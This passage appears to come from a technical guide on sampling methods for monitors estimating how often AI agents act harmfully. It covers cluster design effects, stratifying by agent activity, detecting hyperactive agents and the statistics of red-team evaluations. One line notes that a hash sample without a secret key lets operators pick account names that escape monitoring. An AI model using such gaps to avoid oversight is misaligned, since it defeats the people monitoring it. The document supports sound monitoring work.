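Statisticians call one agent's actions a cluster. In a one-stage cluster sample, the monitor draws agents at random and labels everything they did. In a two-stage sample, the monitor draws agents at random and then labels a random selection of each one's actions. One-stage sampling is better for finding harm that spans many steps. But labeling a single hyperactive agent's actions from the example population would take 1,667 hours at two minutes per action, so most monitors will need a second stage for the busiest agents.

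The monitor can estimate the agent-weighted rate by averaging the harmful shares of randomly drawn agents. To estimate the action-weighted rate from a one-stage sample, the monitor divides the drawn agents' total harmful actions by their total actions. To estimate the same rate from a two-stage sample with 20 labels per agent, the monitor has to weight each agent's harmful share by its number of actions.

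Another way to estimate the action-weighted rate is to pick a random action, find the agent that took it, label a fixed number of that agent's actions, and repeat. This selects agents in proportion to how many actions they took, so the estimate is the unweighted share of labeled actions that are harmful.

A company with live traffic may have no complete list of agents, because new ones keep arriving. It can instead use a hash function, which turns each agent's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The company scales the number to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps every action by agents whose number is below 0.01, which selects about 1% of agents. Servers in different places select the same agents without communicating, and a new agent's first action is enough to determine whether it is in the sample.

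Hashing also makes a rotating panel easy to run. If the company keeps numbers from 0 to 0.01 in one week and from 0.0025 to 0.0125 in the next, it replaces about a quarter of the panel. The hash should include a secret key so that an operator can't work out which account names escape monitoring and register one of those.

The number of actions in a hashed sample is unpredictable. In the example population, a 1% hash selects 110 agents and 10,000 actions on average. About 90% of the time it selects no hyperactive agent and yields about 5,000 actions. Otherwise it yields 55,000 or more, unless the company also samples within agents.

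### The design effect for equal clusters

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike two actions from the same cluster are. For labels that are either harmful or harmless,

ρ = (P(both harmful) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the overall harmful share. Suppose a monitor of the example population picks a random action and then a second one by the same agent. Both are harmful 0.90% of the time, compared with 0.12% for two unrelated actions. This gives a ρ of about 0.24.

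Now suppose the monitor draws k agents and labels m actions from each, for n = km labels. A single label has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The number of harmful labels from one agent has a variance made up of m such terms plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of one agent's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

If the monitor draws the agents independently, the variances of the k totals add up. Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the estimated rate:

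(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A simple random sample of n actions would have a variance of σ²/n, so clustering multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. The statistician Leslie Kish named this factor the design effect in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. The effective sample size, n divided by the design effect, is the number of independently drawn actions that would give the same precision.

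If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering does not reduce precision. If ρ is 1, an agent's actions are either all harmful or all harmless, so labeling more than one per agent adds no information. In the example population, 100 labels from each of 20 agents have a design effect of 24.3, so the 2,000 labels give about as much precision as 82 actions drawn one by one. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for 2,000 actions drawn one by one.

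The formula also shows how many actions to label per agent. If each new agent costs a minutes of reading and each label costs b minutes, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

m = √( (a / b) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

If each agent takes 20 minutes and each label takes one minute, the best m is about 8 when ρ is 0.24 and 44 when ρ is 0.01. The table shows what 100 hours of work would yield in the example population if the monitor finds agents by picking random actions.

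| Labels per agent | Agents | Total labels | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 285 | 1.0 | 285 |
| 8 | 214 | 1,712 | 2.7 | 646 |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 5.5 | 548 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 24.3 | 205 |

The last two rows don't account for light agents having only 10 actions to label. Even so, the monitor who collects 5,000 labels gets a less precise estimate than the one who collects 285.

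### Agents of unequal size

When a monitor labels everything that the drawn agents did, m differs from agent to agent. The same derivation works if agent j contributes mⱼ labels. There are then Σmⱼ variance terms and Σmⱼ(mⱼ − 1) covariances, and the design effect becomes

1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ, where m̃ = Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ

This m̃ is a size-weighted mean, the average number of actions by the agent behind a randomly chosen action, while the plain mean is the average over agents. In the example population, the plain mean is 91 and the size-weighted mean is 25,161, because half of all actions come from agents that take 50,000 each.

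Suppose a monitor draws 100 agents at random and labels all their actions, which total 9,083 on average. If ρ were only 0.01, the plain mean would give a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 4,800, whereas the correct mean would give a design effect of 253 and an effective sample size of 36. With the population's actual ρ of 0.24, the design effect is about 5,900 and the effective sample size is about 1.5.

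Even this may be too optimistic. The unequal-size formula requires, among other conditions, that cluster size is unrelated to the outcome and that ρ is the same in every cluster (Noonan, 2026, *The Exceedance Design Effect*). The example population meets neither condition, because its most harmful agents are also among its largest. Weighting each agent by its number of pairs of actions raises ρ to 0.45 and reduces the effective sample size to below one.

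The formula can also overestimate the effect of clustering. Noonan tested it on 25,028 scored pieces of reasoning about 500 questions, where questions with more pieces tended to have lower scores. The formula predicted that clustering would make the standard deviation 5.55 times as large, but the measured factor was 4.46.

An effective sample size near one is a warning that the estimate doesn't behave like an ordinary average at all. A random 100 agents miss both harmful hyperactive agents 98% of the time, and the possible results are far apart:

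| Hyperactive agents among the 100 | Chance | Typical estimate of the action-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmless ones only | 6.9% | Under 0.1% |
| At least one harmful one | 1.8% | 28% |

The true rate is 3.45%. The monitor would need to draw about 8,550 of the 11,010 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two harmful ones.

The same 100 agents give a much better estimate of the agent-weighted rate, which is 0.55%. If the light agents' 500 harmful actions come from 500 different agents, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Missing the two harmful hyperactive agents hardly affects this estimate.

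A monitor can't tell how serious the problem is from the sampled agents alone, because a typical sample of 100 has no hyperactive agent and a size-weighted mean of about 320. The monitor should compute m̃ from the action counts of all agents in the log.

### When a sample of actions needs a correction

Whether an estimate from agents' actions needs a correction for clustering depends on how analysts drew the sample and what they want to infer from it. Analysts often assume that every such estimate needs one because actions by the same agent are alike.

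A simple random sample of 2,000 actions from the complete 30-day log would include about 100 from each hyperactive agent, and those 100 labels would be alike. But every action has the same chance of selection, and selecting one doesn't make selecting another by the same agent more likely. The ordinary standard error of 0.41 points is therefore correct for the harm rate of the logged agents in this month.

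Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this with a simulation in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They created 10 million people in 100 equal clusters and gave a random half of the people a treatment. The treatment raised the outcome by one in half of the clusters and lowered it by one in the others, so the true average effect was zero. They then drew a random 1% of the people 10,000 times. Ordinary standard errors averaged 0.007, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 95.0% of the time. Clustered standard errors averaged 0.051, and their intervals were far too wide, containing the true effect every time.

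The clustered errors would have been right if the 100 clusters were a few out of many and the researcher wanted to draw conclusions about the many. Abadie and colleagues point out that the sample itself cannot show whether other clusters exist, so the researcher has to know how the data were collected. They also assume that the largest cluster is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, which is doubtful for agents with heavy-tailed activity.

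The monitor with 2,000 random actions might instead want to know how much harm to expect from agents of this kind in general. The 11,010 agents are then a sample too, and another 11,010 could easily include no harmful hyperactive agent, or five. Clustering by agent gives a standard error of about 2.0 points, nearly five times the ordinary one. Labelling more actions barely reduces this error. A monitor who labelled all one million actions would know this month's rate exactly but would still have a standard error of about 1.9 points for agents in general.

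Claims about later periods have the same problem, and they can also be wrong because the agents' models, instructions or uses have changed. Clustering by agent accounts for the uncertainty from drawing a new set of agents from the same source, but not for these changes.

Anthropic's study of tool calls reports 95% intervals of less than 0.5% for the share of calls in each field, such as software engineering. That is plausible for a random sample of nearly a million calls, since the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of at most 0.1 percentage points. The intervals need no cluster correction when they describe only the mix of calls that went through Anthropic's public API between late 2025 and early 2026, as Claude classified them.

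The interval doesn't cover Claude's classification errors, other companies' models or a different set of customers. If a coding company that made 5% of all calls moved to a competitor, software engineering's share would drop from 50% to 47.4%, a change more than five times the 0.5% limit. A reader who wants to know what agents in general do should treat customers as the clusters and expect a much wider interval.

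A sample of actions needs a correction if the monitor drew it in groups. Labeling every action from 24 random hours produces a cluster sample with hours as the clusters, even if nobody thought of it that way.

### Why corrections fail when a few agents dominate

Analysts seldom know ρ, so they usually use cluster-robust standard errors, which don't require it. If agent j has mⱼ labels, hⱼ of them harmful, and the estimated rate is p̂, the variance is roughly

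Σ(hⱼ − p̂mⱼ)² / n²

The term in brackets is how many more harmful labels the agent has than it would have at the average rate. If labels within agents are alike, these differences are large, which increases the standard error. An alternative is the cluster bootstrap. The analyst redraws whole agents from the sample with replacement, recomputes the rate, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results.

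Both methods work well with many clusters of similar size, but they fail badly with 100 random agents from the example population. In a typical sample, the formula gives an interval from about 0.6% to 1.2%, and the bootstrap gives much the same. Neither interval contains the true value of 3.45%, because the sample has no agent like the two that do most of the harm, and resampling can't add one.

In the rare sample that does include one harmful hyperactive agent, the formula gives an interval of roughly 23% to 32%, which is also wrong. The bootstrap leaves that agent out of 37% of its redrawn samples, so its estimates cluster near 1% and near 28%, and its interval covers nearly everything in between.

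*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) shows when such methods fail. The usual factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, and the paper proves that estimates follow that distribution in large samples only if the largest cluster's contribution becomes negligible. Otherwise, the total error is roughly proportional to the largest cluster's error, however many clusters there are. The common bootstraps for clustered data fail for the same reason.

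They describe cluster sizes by a tail exponent b, which is 1 less than the power-law exponent used earlier for Moltbook. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 5.3% of the time if b is 1.75, 8.7% if it is 1.50, and 25.0% if it is 1.25. Price and colleagues' slope for the busiest Moltbook agents corresponds to a b of 1.21. Holtz's exponent corresponds to 0.70, which is outside the range the theory covers.

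Chiang and colleagues also checked 31 articles from two leading economics journals that used cluster-robust standard errors, and rejected the normal distribution for 24 of them. A simple first check is to divide the square of the largest cluster's size by the total sample size. The result should be close to zero, but it was 1 or more in 55% of the articles and is 2,500 in the complete log of the example population.

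A cluster can cause trouble even when it is a small part of the data. Yomakou, Taamouti and Tsyawo (2026) explain in *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* that the largest cluster's share of the sample can shrink toward zero while this ratio does not. An agent that takes 1,000 of a million actions accounts for only 0.1% of them, but the ratio is already 1. They also stress that a high ratio doesn't prove that the usual interval is wrong, because that depends on how similar the actions within clusters are.

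The same limits apply to newer methods. In *Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs*, Chiba and Morikawa (2026) develop a general theory of precise estimation from survey samples that requires the largest cluster's share of the population to shrink toward zero as the population grows, for both one-stage and two-stage cluster samples. Moderate inequality in cluster size is easier to handle. In simulations with 2,000 observations in 50 unequal clusters, most of the corrected tests in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) gave false alarms at close to the intended 5% rate.

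Chiang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, subsampling, recomputes the statistic on many smaller subsets of the clusters and uses the spread of the results in place of 1.96. It keeps the original estimate but requires b above 1, so it might work for Price and colleagues' slope and wouldn't work for Holtz's. The second gives every cluster equal weight and works even when b is 1.

However, equal weights change what the analyst is estimating. In the example population, the estimate is of the agent-weighted rate, 0.55%, instead of the action-weighted rate, 3.45%. Yomakou and colleagues show that reweighting leaves the target unchanged if every cluster has the same underlying value, which is plausible for some economic relationships but not for agents' harm rates. They also note that a 2025 revision of Chiang and colleagues' paper replaced the reweighting proposal with a new kind of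 bootstrap.

Neither remedy helps a monitor whose sample has missed the harmful agents. A better solution is to change the sample, either by drawing single actions from the whole log or by including the largest agents with certainty. The monitor can also report how much the result depends on individual agents. Removing one of the two harmful agents lowers the example population's rate from 3.45% to 2.05%, and removing both lowers it to 0.5%. Readers will probably learn more from these three rates than from a standard error.

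### Clustering in AI evaluations

Researchers who test AI models before release have also started to correct for clustering. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended this early on, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Many tests ask several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage will get several wrong. Miller found that clustered standard errors on some popular tests were more than three times as large as ordinary ones, which means a design effect of more than nine.

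Safety tests have similar groups because many prompts often come from one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a test of 1,000 prompts gives about as much information as 290 independent prompts.

Kaur's main example is the report that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. Out of 328 prompts, four led to a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users encounter individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate a rate per response. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the number of harmful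 responses could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

The unit matters even more when a tester adapts. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, because a different expert might have taken another path from the start. Similarly, a burst of 50,000 posts from one script may reflect a single decision by its operator. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found that none gave the information needed to judge how similar results were within groups.

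Monitors also need to allow for clustering when they check a language model's labels against human ones, because a model may misjudge one agent's style again and again. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied this for texts by human authors. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with a ρ of about 0.1, and tested it on samples of 5 to 50 people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the 600 texts are worth only about 150. These are the shares of 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy:

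| Method | Share containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Effective sample size only | 93.0% |
| Effective sample size, adjusted for the small number of people | 94.7% |
| Redrawing people | 91.7% |
| Redrawing people, then texts within each person | 94.7% |

When there are few people, the adjustment replaces 1.96 with a larger factor, such as 2.09 for 20 people. A monitor who has checked 600 labels from 20 agents should also use 2.09.

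Anglin raises the same question as Abadie and colleagues. Researchers need to allow for people they haven't seen only if they will use a classifier on people outside their collection. On a platform where new agents arrive every day, a monitor will normally be used on agents outside the collection, so researchers need to allow for them.

Both Anglin and Kaur use the average cluster size to calculate the design effect. This is reasonable when clusters are similar in size, as in Anglin's simulation, where each person wrote about 30 texts, with a standard deviation of 5. A monitor who used the same method when sampling whole agents would use a cluster size of 91 for the example population instead of 25,161.

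A sample's effective size also depends on what is being estimated. Noonan studied cutoffs, such as the score that 95% of a population falls below. A monitor might use one to decide which actions are suspicious enough for human review. The effective size then depends on whether actions in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. In one experiment, Noonan repeatedly sampled whole documents from a collection of 946, drawing about 1,000 sentences each time. The sentences were as informative as 217 independent ones for estimating the median score, and 621 for the 95th percentile. Sentences from the same document were often on the same side of the median, but very high scores were more scattered across documents.

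The correlation between scores can be misleading when a monitor counts only the scores above a cutoff. For 11,873 reading questions grouped by paragraph, Noonan found a correlation of about zero between the scores of questions on the same paragraph, but a correlation of 0.064 for whether those scores were in the top tenth. With 100 actions per agent, a correlation of zero would give a design effect of 1, and a correlation of 0.064 would give 7.3. A monitor should therefore estimate ρ separately for each cutoff. It should also estimate ρ separately for each kind of harm, because an agent that spams a site may do so in every post, while password leaks could be scattered across many agents.

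## Stratifying by author

A small random sample of agents will usually miss the few hyperactive ones. A monitor can avoid this by first counting every agent's actions and then including the busiest agents in the sample.

### How business surveys and audits treat large units

Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they survey companies, because a few large ones account for much of a country's sales. *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) describes the usual design. The agency puts the largest companies in a "take-all" stratum and surveys every one. It sorts the rest by size into "take-some" strata and draws a random sample from each.

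American auditors do much the same. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from their regulator, the PCAOB, an auditor individually examines items that could each contain more error than the audit can tolerate. The auditor samples the other items, scales up the errors found there, and adds the errors from the large items without scaling them. For example, if every twentieth small invoice is sampled and those invoices are overstated by a total of $3,000, the projected error is $60,000. A $10,000 error in a large invoice brings the total to $70,000.

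The audit rule also works for agents. Suppose the tolerable error for the example population is 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 harmful actions in a million. Any agent with more than 5,000 actions could cause an error that large by itself, so the take-all stratum should include every such agent, which here means the ten hyperactive ones.

A company in a take-all stratum usually fills in one questionnaire, but an agent may have 50,000 actions to judge. The monitor can include all ten agents and label only a random sample of each one's actions. All ten are then certain to be in the sample, and chance affects only which of their actions are labeled.

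### The stratified estimate

Suppose each hyperactive agent is its own stratum, the regular agents form another, and the light agents form the last, for 12 strata in all. As with strata of hours, the monitor weights each stratum's harmful share by its share of all actions:

p̂ = Σ Wₕp̂ₕ

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of all actions and p̂ₕ is the harmful share of its labels. The variance of this estimate is

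Σ Wₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ² / nₕ

where Nₕ is the number of actions in the stratum, nₕ is the number the monitor labels, and Sₕ² is the variance of the labels, which is close to pₕ(1 − pₕ). If the monitor labels every action in a stratum, the middle factor is zero and the stratum adds nothing to the variance. When labels are scarce, that factor is close to 1 and can be ignored.

Proportional allocation divides the labels among the strata in proportion to their actions. With 2,000 labels, each hyperactive agent gets 100, the regular agents together get 800, and the light agents together get 200. The standard error is 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for a simple random sample of actions. A simple random sample averages about 200 labels from the two harmful agents but could easily have 175 or 225, and stratifying removes this source of error. A monitor who has already labeled a simple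 random sample can get nearly the same gain by applying the stratum weights afterwards.

### Dividing the labels

Some strata need more labels than others. If all the actions in a stratum are harmless, one label is as informative as a thousand, whereas an agent that does harm in 30% of its actions needs many labels. One more label in a stratum reduces the variance by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². The best division makes this reduction equal in every stratum, since otherwise moving a label from one stratum to another would help. This gives Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

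nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WⱼSⱼ

Stratifying by author reduces the standard error to 0.21 points in the example population. A simple random sample would need about 7,800 labels to be as precise.

| Division of 2,000 labels | Each harmful hyperactive agent | Each harmless hyperactive agent | Regular agents | Light agents | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 100 | About 100 | About 800 | About 200 | 0.41 |
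| Proportional | 100 | 100 | 800 | 200 | 0.36 |
| Square root of actions | 140 | 140 | 397 | 199 | 0.34 |
| Neyman | 494 | 0 | 859 | 152 | 0.21 |
| Neyman, at least 50 per stratum | 396 | 50 | 687 | 122 | 0.23 |
| Two phases | 272 | 81 | 647 | 162 | 0.26 |

A monitor cannot achieve the 0.21 in practice, because Neyman allocation requires the variances, which depend on the harm rates the monitor is trying to find. The IMF's *Sampling Issues in Price Collection* makes the same point about price surveys, that nobody can optimise a sample without an initial estimate of variance. Neyman allocation also gives the eight harmless agents no labels, which is safe only if the monitor already knows they are harmless. If one of them did harm in 10% of its actions, the estimate would be 0.5 points too low and the sample would not reveal the error.

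Requiring at least 50 labels per stratum raises the standard error only to 0.23 points. If the monitor finds no harm in the resulting 400 labels for the eight agents, their combined harm rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. At that limit, these agents could add at most 0.3 points to the overall rate.

The monitor can estimate the variances by first labeling 50 actions from each of the 12 strata, then divide the other 1,400 labels according to those estimates. But 50 labels from the regular agents have a 60% chance of including no harmful action, in which case the estimated variance is zero and the formula gives those agents no more labels. Adding two imaginary labels to each stratum's count, one harmful and one harmless, prevents this. If the initial labels include 15 harmful actions from each of the two harmful agents and none from any other agent, this method gives the division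 in the table's last row, with a standard error of about 0.26 points.

Simply pooling the labels from both phases biases the estimate slightly downward, because a stratum that by chance shows no harm in the first phase gets fewer new labels to correct the underestimate. The monitor can avoid this bias by setting each phase's weight before the first phase begins.

Power allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and doesn't require variances. The table uses the square root. Statisticians developed the method for surveys that need a usable figure for every province or industry as well as the national total. Hidiroglou compared several powers on simulated Canadian retail data and found that 0.1 to 0.3 gave a reasonable compromise. A monitor that must report on several kinds of agent could use power allocation to avoid neglecting the smaller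 groups.

The best division of labels also depends on which rate the monitor is estimating. Neyman allocation for the action-weighted rate leaves only 152 labels for the light agents, who make up 91% of all agents. With this allocation, the agent-weighted rate of 0.55% would have a standard error of 0.52 points. A monitor estimating only the agent-weighted rate should give the light agents about 1,750 labels, which reduces the standard error to 0.16 points.

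### Placing the boundary

When the sampling units are agents, Neyman's formula can show which ones to take with certainty. Suppose the monitor wants to draw 100 agents to estimate the total number of harmful actions. The formula gives 94 hyperactive agents, but only ten exist. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) explains that this almost always happens in business statistics. The solution is to take all ten and apply the formula again to the other strata, which gives 43 regular and 47 light agents. If the monitor labels 200 actions by each hyperactive agent, 20 by each regular agent and all 10 by each light agent, it needs 3,330 labels and gets a standard error of about 0.27 points.

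This still assumes that someone has sorted the agents into groups. Lavallée and Hidiroglou's *On the stratification of skewed populations* (1988) introduced a method for finding the boundaries, which needs a size for every unit, a target precision and a chosen number of strata:

1. Sort the units by size and choose trial boundaries. Everything above the highest boundary is the take-all stratum.
2. Compute each stratum's share of the units, its mean size and the variance of size within it.
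3. Compute the total sample size that would reach the target precision with these boundaries.
4. Move each boundary to the point where a small further shift would not reduce the sample size, treating the values from step 2 as fixed.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the boundaries stop moving.

The method can settle on boundaries that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Gunning, Horgan and Keogh (2008), in *An Implementation Strategy for Efficient Convergence of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou Stratification*, suggest starting with boundaries that are each a fixed multiple of the one before. If sizes are spread fairly evenly within each stratum, these boundaries make the standard deviation about the same fraction of the mean in every stratum, which tends to be true of the best design. For a list of American cities divided into six strata, starting this way reduced the sample needed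 for the same precision from 163 to 146. It did worse in one case, for the least skewed of their four populations.

For agents with between 10 and 50,000 actions, dividing the range into three strata, each with an upper limit 17.1 times its lower limit, puts the boundaries at 171 and 2,924 actions. These boundaries exactly separate the light, regular and hyperactive agents in the example population.

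A take-all stratum can also be wasteful if everything else goes into a single take-some stratum. In Hidiroglou's simulation of 555 car and parts dealers in Alberta, that design needed a sample of 378, while two take-some strata without a take-all stratum needed 191. A take-all stratum with two take-some strata needed 167. The simulated dealers were less unequal than real ones, because Hidiroglou had removed the 21 largest of the 2,000 businesses in the original data to make a standard curve fit. A take-all stratum would probably help more if the inequality were more extreme.

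The standard method chooses boundaries that are good for estimating size, assuming that whatever the survey measures is closely related to size. That assumption is reasonable for a company's sales and number of employees, but an agent's activity may be a poor predictor of its harm rate. The R package in Baillargeon and Rivest (2011), *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification*, lets users specify a looser relationship. Monitors who have no labels to estimate that relationship can start with the audit rule.

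### Finding the busiest agents as data arrive

A monitor with a complete log can simply count each agent's actions. Counters for 1.5 million accounts fit easily in a laptop's memory. Approximate counting is useful when there are far more identifiers, such as one for every short session, or when the monitor has to decide immediately whose actions to store.

Space-Saving, which Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi introduced in *Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*, uses a fixed number of counters, k. If an agent already has a counter, its next action adds one. If the agent has none and all k are in use, it takes over the counter with the lowest count and adds one to that count. For example, if there are two counters, with agent A at 5 and agent B at 3, an action by agent C replaces B with C at a count of 4. C has acted only once, so its count is 3 too high.

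Inheriting the count prevents a busy newcomer from repeatedly losing its counter before it builds up its own total. Counts can be too high but never too low, and *An Evaluation of Software Sketches* (2023) gives the largest possible error as the total number of actions divided by k. With 100 counters and the example population's million actions, the error is at most 10,000. Every hyperactive agent is certain to appear on the final list, with a count between 50,000 and 60,000. The other 90 places go to much less active agents. Their counts may be mostly inherited, which the monitor can detect by recording how much each agent inherited.

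Sample-and-hold comes from internet traffic measurement. Estan and Varghese (2003), in *New Directions in Traffic Measurement and Accounting*, wanted to find the largest flows of data through a router that had too little fast memory to count them all. Applied to agents, the method selects each action with a small probability p. Once it has selected one of an agent's actions, it counts every later action by that agent. The chance of missing an agent with x actions entirely is

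(1 − p)^x

and for a busy agent, about 1/p actions go by on average before counting starts. With p at 1 in 1,000, the method would be practically certain to find all ten hyperactive agents, and would also track about 330 regular and 100 light ones. Adding 1,000 to a hyperactive agent's count gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1,000, or 2%. Ordinary sampling at the same rate would catch about 50 of the agent's actions, for a standard error of 14%. The correction makes sense only for large counts, since adding 1,000 to a light agent's count would be absurd.

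If the monitor also stores the actions it counts, it loses the start of each burst. For an agent acting 14 times a second, the 1,000 missing actions cover about 72 seconds. An agent that did all its harm in the first minute could therefore look harmless. Estan and Varghese also keep the entries for large flows from one measurement period to the next, so counting starts immediately. This works for agents that stay busy, but not for one that acts in a single burst.

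### Agents that change stratum

An agent that was light last month may become hyperactive this month. This isn't a problem if the monitor assigns strata after the month ends, but a monitor that samples live traffic has to rely on earlier counts. Suppose it samples 100 of the 10,000 agents classed as light, so that each represents 100 agents. One of the 10,000 then takes 50,000 actions, 15,000 of them harmful. There is a 99% chance that this agent isn't in the sample and its harm goes unnoticed. If it is in the sample, each of its harmful actions counts 100 times, so this agent alone adds 1.5 million harmful actions to the estimate.

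Business statisticians call such units stratum jumpers. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of domain means from business surveys*, warn that jumpers can make the weights vary extremely. In simulations for *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates* (Krapavickaitė, 2022), even a low probability of changing stratum greatly affected accuracy. According to Hidiroglou, statisticians running one-time surveys usually keep the original weight and use the new classification only for reporting. This avoids bias, but a jumper in the sample still produces an enormous estimate. Reducing the jumper's weight makes estimates steadier but can bias them.

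Monitors of agents can do better by assigning actions, rather than agents, to strata, because a log records each action as it happens. For example, each agent's first 1,000 actions of the month could go into a shared ordinary stratum and all its later ones into a stratum for that agent alone. An action's stratum then never changes. In the example population, each of the two harmful agents would get its own stratum 72 seconds into its burst, and the ordinary stratum would hold 510,000 actions, 1.0% of them harmful.

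Agents that go silent should stay in the sample as zeros. Suppose 40 of 100 sampled agents are inactive. If the monitor drops them and multiplies the average of the other 60 by 10,000, the number of agents on the full list, it overstates the total by two-thirds.

### Power users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab sampled very active users separately in a study of emotional conversations with ChatGPT (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The study concerns chatbot users rather than agents, but the sampling problem is the same. It compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with the model aloud. Anyone among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day joined the "power users" and stayed in that group for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice mode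 users.

Studying such rare users required separate sampling. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a random sample of 100,000 would include, on average, only about 0.25 users from a given day's top 1,000.

Language models searched the conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as loneliness or seeking support. Every sign was more common in power users' conversations than in the control group's, and some were more than twice as common. Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of these users showed a typical sign rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

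This shows that heavy users differ greatly from one another, so a single average for a take-all stratum can hide those differences. It doesn't show that the busiest users had the most emotional conversations, because the researchers ranked these 6,000 users by how often each sign appeared, not by how much they used ChatGPT.

The survey results were less striking. The two groups gave broadly similar answers across 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. The replies may therefore underrepresent people who used only the phone app, including some of the heaviest voice users.

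The rule for joining the power users also affects the results. One extremely busy day was enough to qualify, but someone who ranked 1,500th every day would never be included. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they began following people only after heavy use had started, which may bias their observations. Most signs stayed level or became less frequent over time. Some of that decline could be a return to normal after an unusually intense period, though the researchers selected people by message count rather than emotional content.

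The study reports the two groups separately and doesn't combine them into a rate for everyone who used the voice mode. Combining them would require each group's share of all voice conversations and a way to avoid counting power users who were also in the control group. Anyone who uses this design to monitor agents should record the information needed for both from the start.

### Caps, duplicates and excluded accounts

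Researchers often use simpler methods to keep a few accounts from dominating their data. They keep a limited number of items per author, remove repeated texts, or drop the busiest accounts. Each of these changes the rate they are estimating:

| Treatment of the example population | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| All actions | 3.45% |
| At most 10 random actions per agent | 0.55% |
| At most 100 | 0.78% |
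| At most 1,000 | 1.00% |
| At most 10,000 | 1.75% |
| Duplicates removed, if each harmful agent repeats one harmful post | 0.46% |
| Duplicates removed, if each harmless hyperactive agent repeats one post | 5.75% |
| Ten busiest agents excluded | 0.90% |

With a cap of c actions per agent, the rate becomes

Σ min(xᵢ, c)rᵢ / Σ min(xᵢ, c)

where xᵢ is the number of actions by agent i and rᵢ is its harmful share. A cap of 10 gives the agent-weighted rate here, because every agent has at least 10 actions. With no cap, the formula gives the action-weighted rate. Caps in between give a mixture that is hard to interpret and depends on an arbitrary number. Keeping each agent's first 100 actions instead of a random 100 would also favor early behavior. A monitor can safely cap the number of labels per agent instead, as in a two-stage sample, because the weights correct for it.

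Removing duplicates gives the harmful share of distinct texts, which can be far below or far above the harmful share of all actions. In the first duplicate row of the table, 30,000 harmful posts become two. In the second, almost 400,000 harmless posts disappear and the harmful ones remain. The result also depends on how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates, and a language model can easily reword a message each time. The monitor can still save work by labeling each distinct text once and counting that label for every copy. This works for a leaked password but not for spam, where the repetition is part of the harm.

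Excluding the busiest accounts gives the rate among everyone else. Someone studying ordinary agents may want that rate, but it isn't a cautious estimate for the whole platform. In the example population, the harmful share without the ten hyperactive agents is 0.90%, about a quarter of the true value. If all ten had been harmless, the true share would have been 0.45%, and excluding them would have given an estimate twice as high.

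Statistical agencies sometimes leave out part of a population too, but usually the smallest units. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes this as cut-off sampling, in which an agency accepts some bias because small businesses add little to the total. Leaving out the 10,000 light agents would change the example population's rate only from 3.45% to 3.78%. Leaving out just the ten busiest agents would cause a much larger error.

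A stratified sample lets the monitor report rates both with and without the ten busiest accounts. It can report 3.45% for the whole population, 0.90% for the 11,000 other agents, and a separate rate for each of the ten.

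## Sampling likely harm more often

Stratifying by author works when an agent's activity level helps locate harm. Some harms are rare and scattered, and action counts don't help find them. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a simple random sample of 2,000 actions has an 82% chance of containing no harmful actions.

### What a sample without harm means

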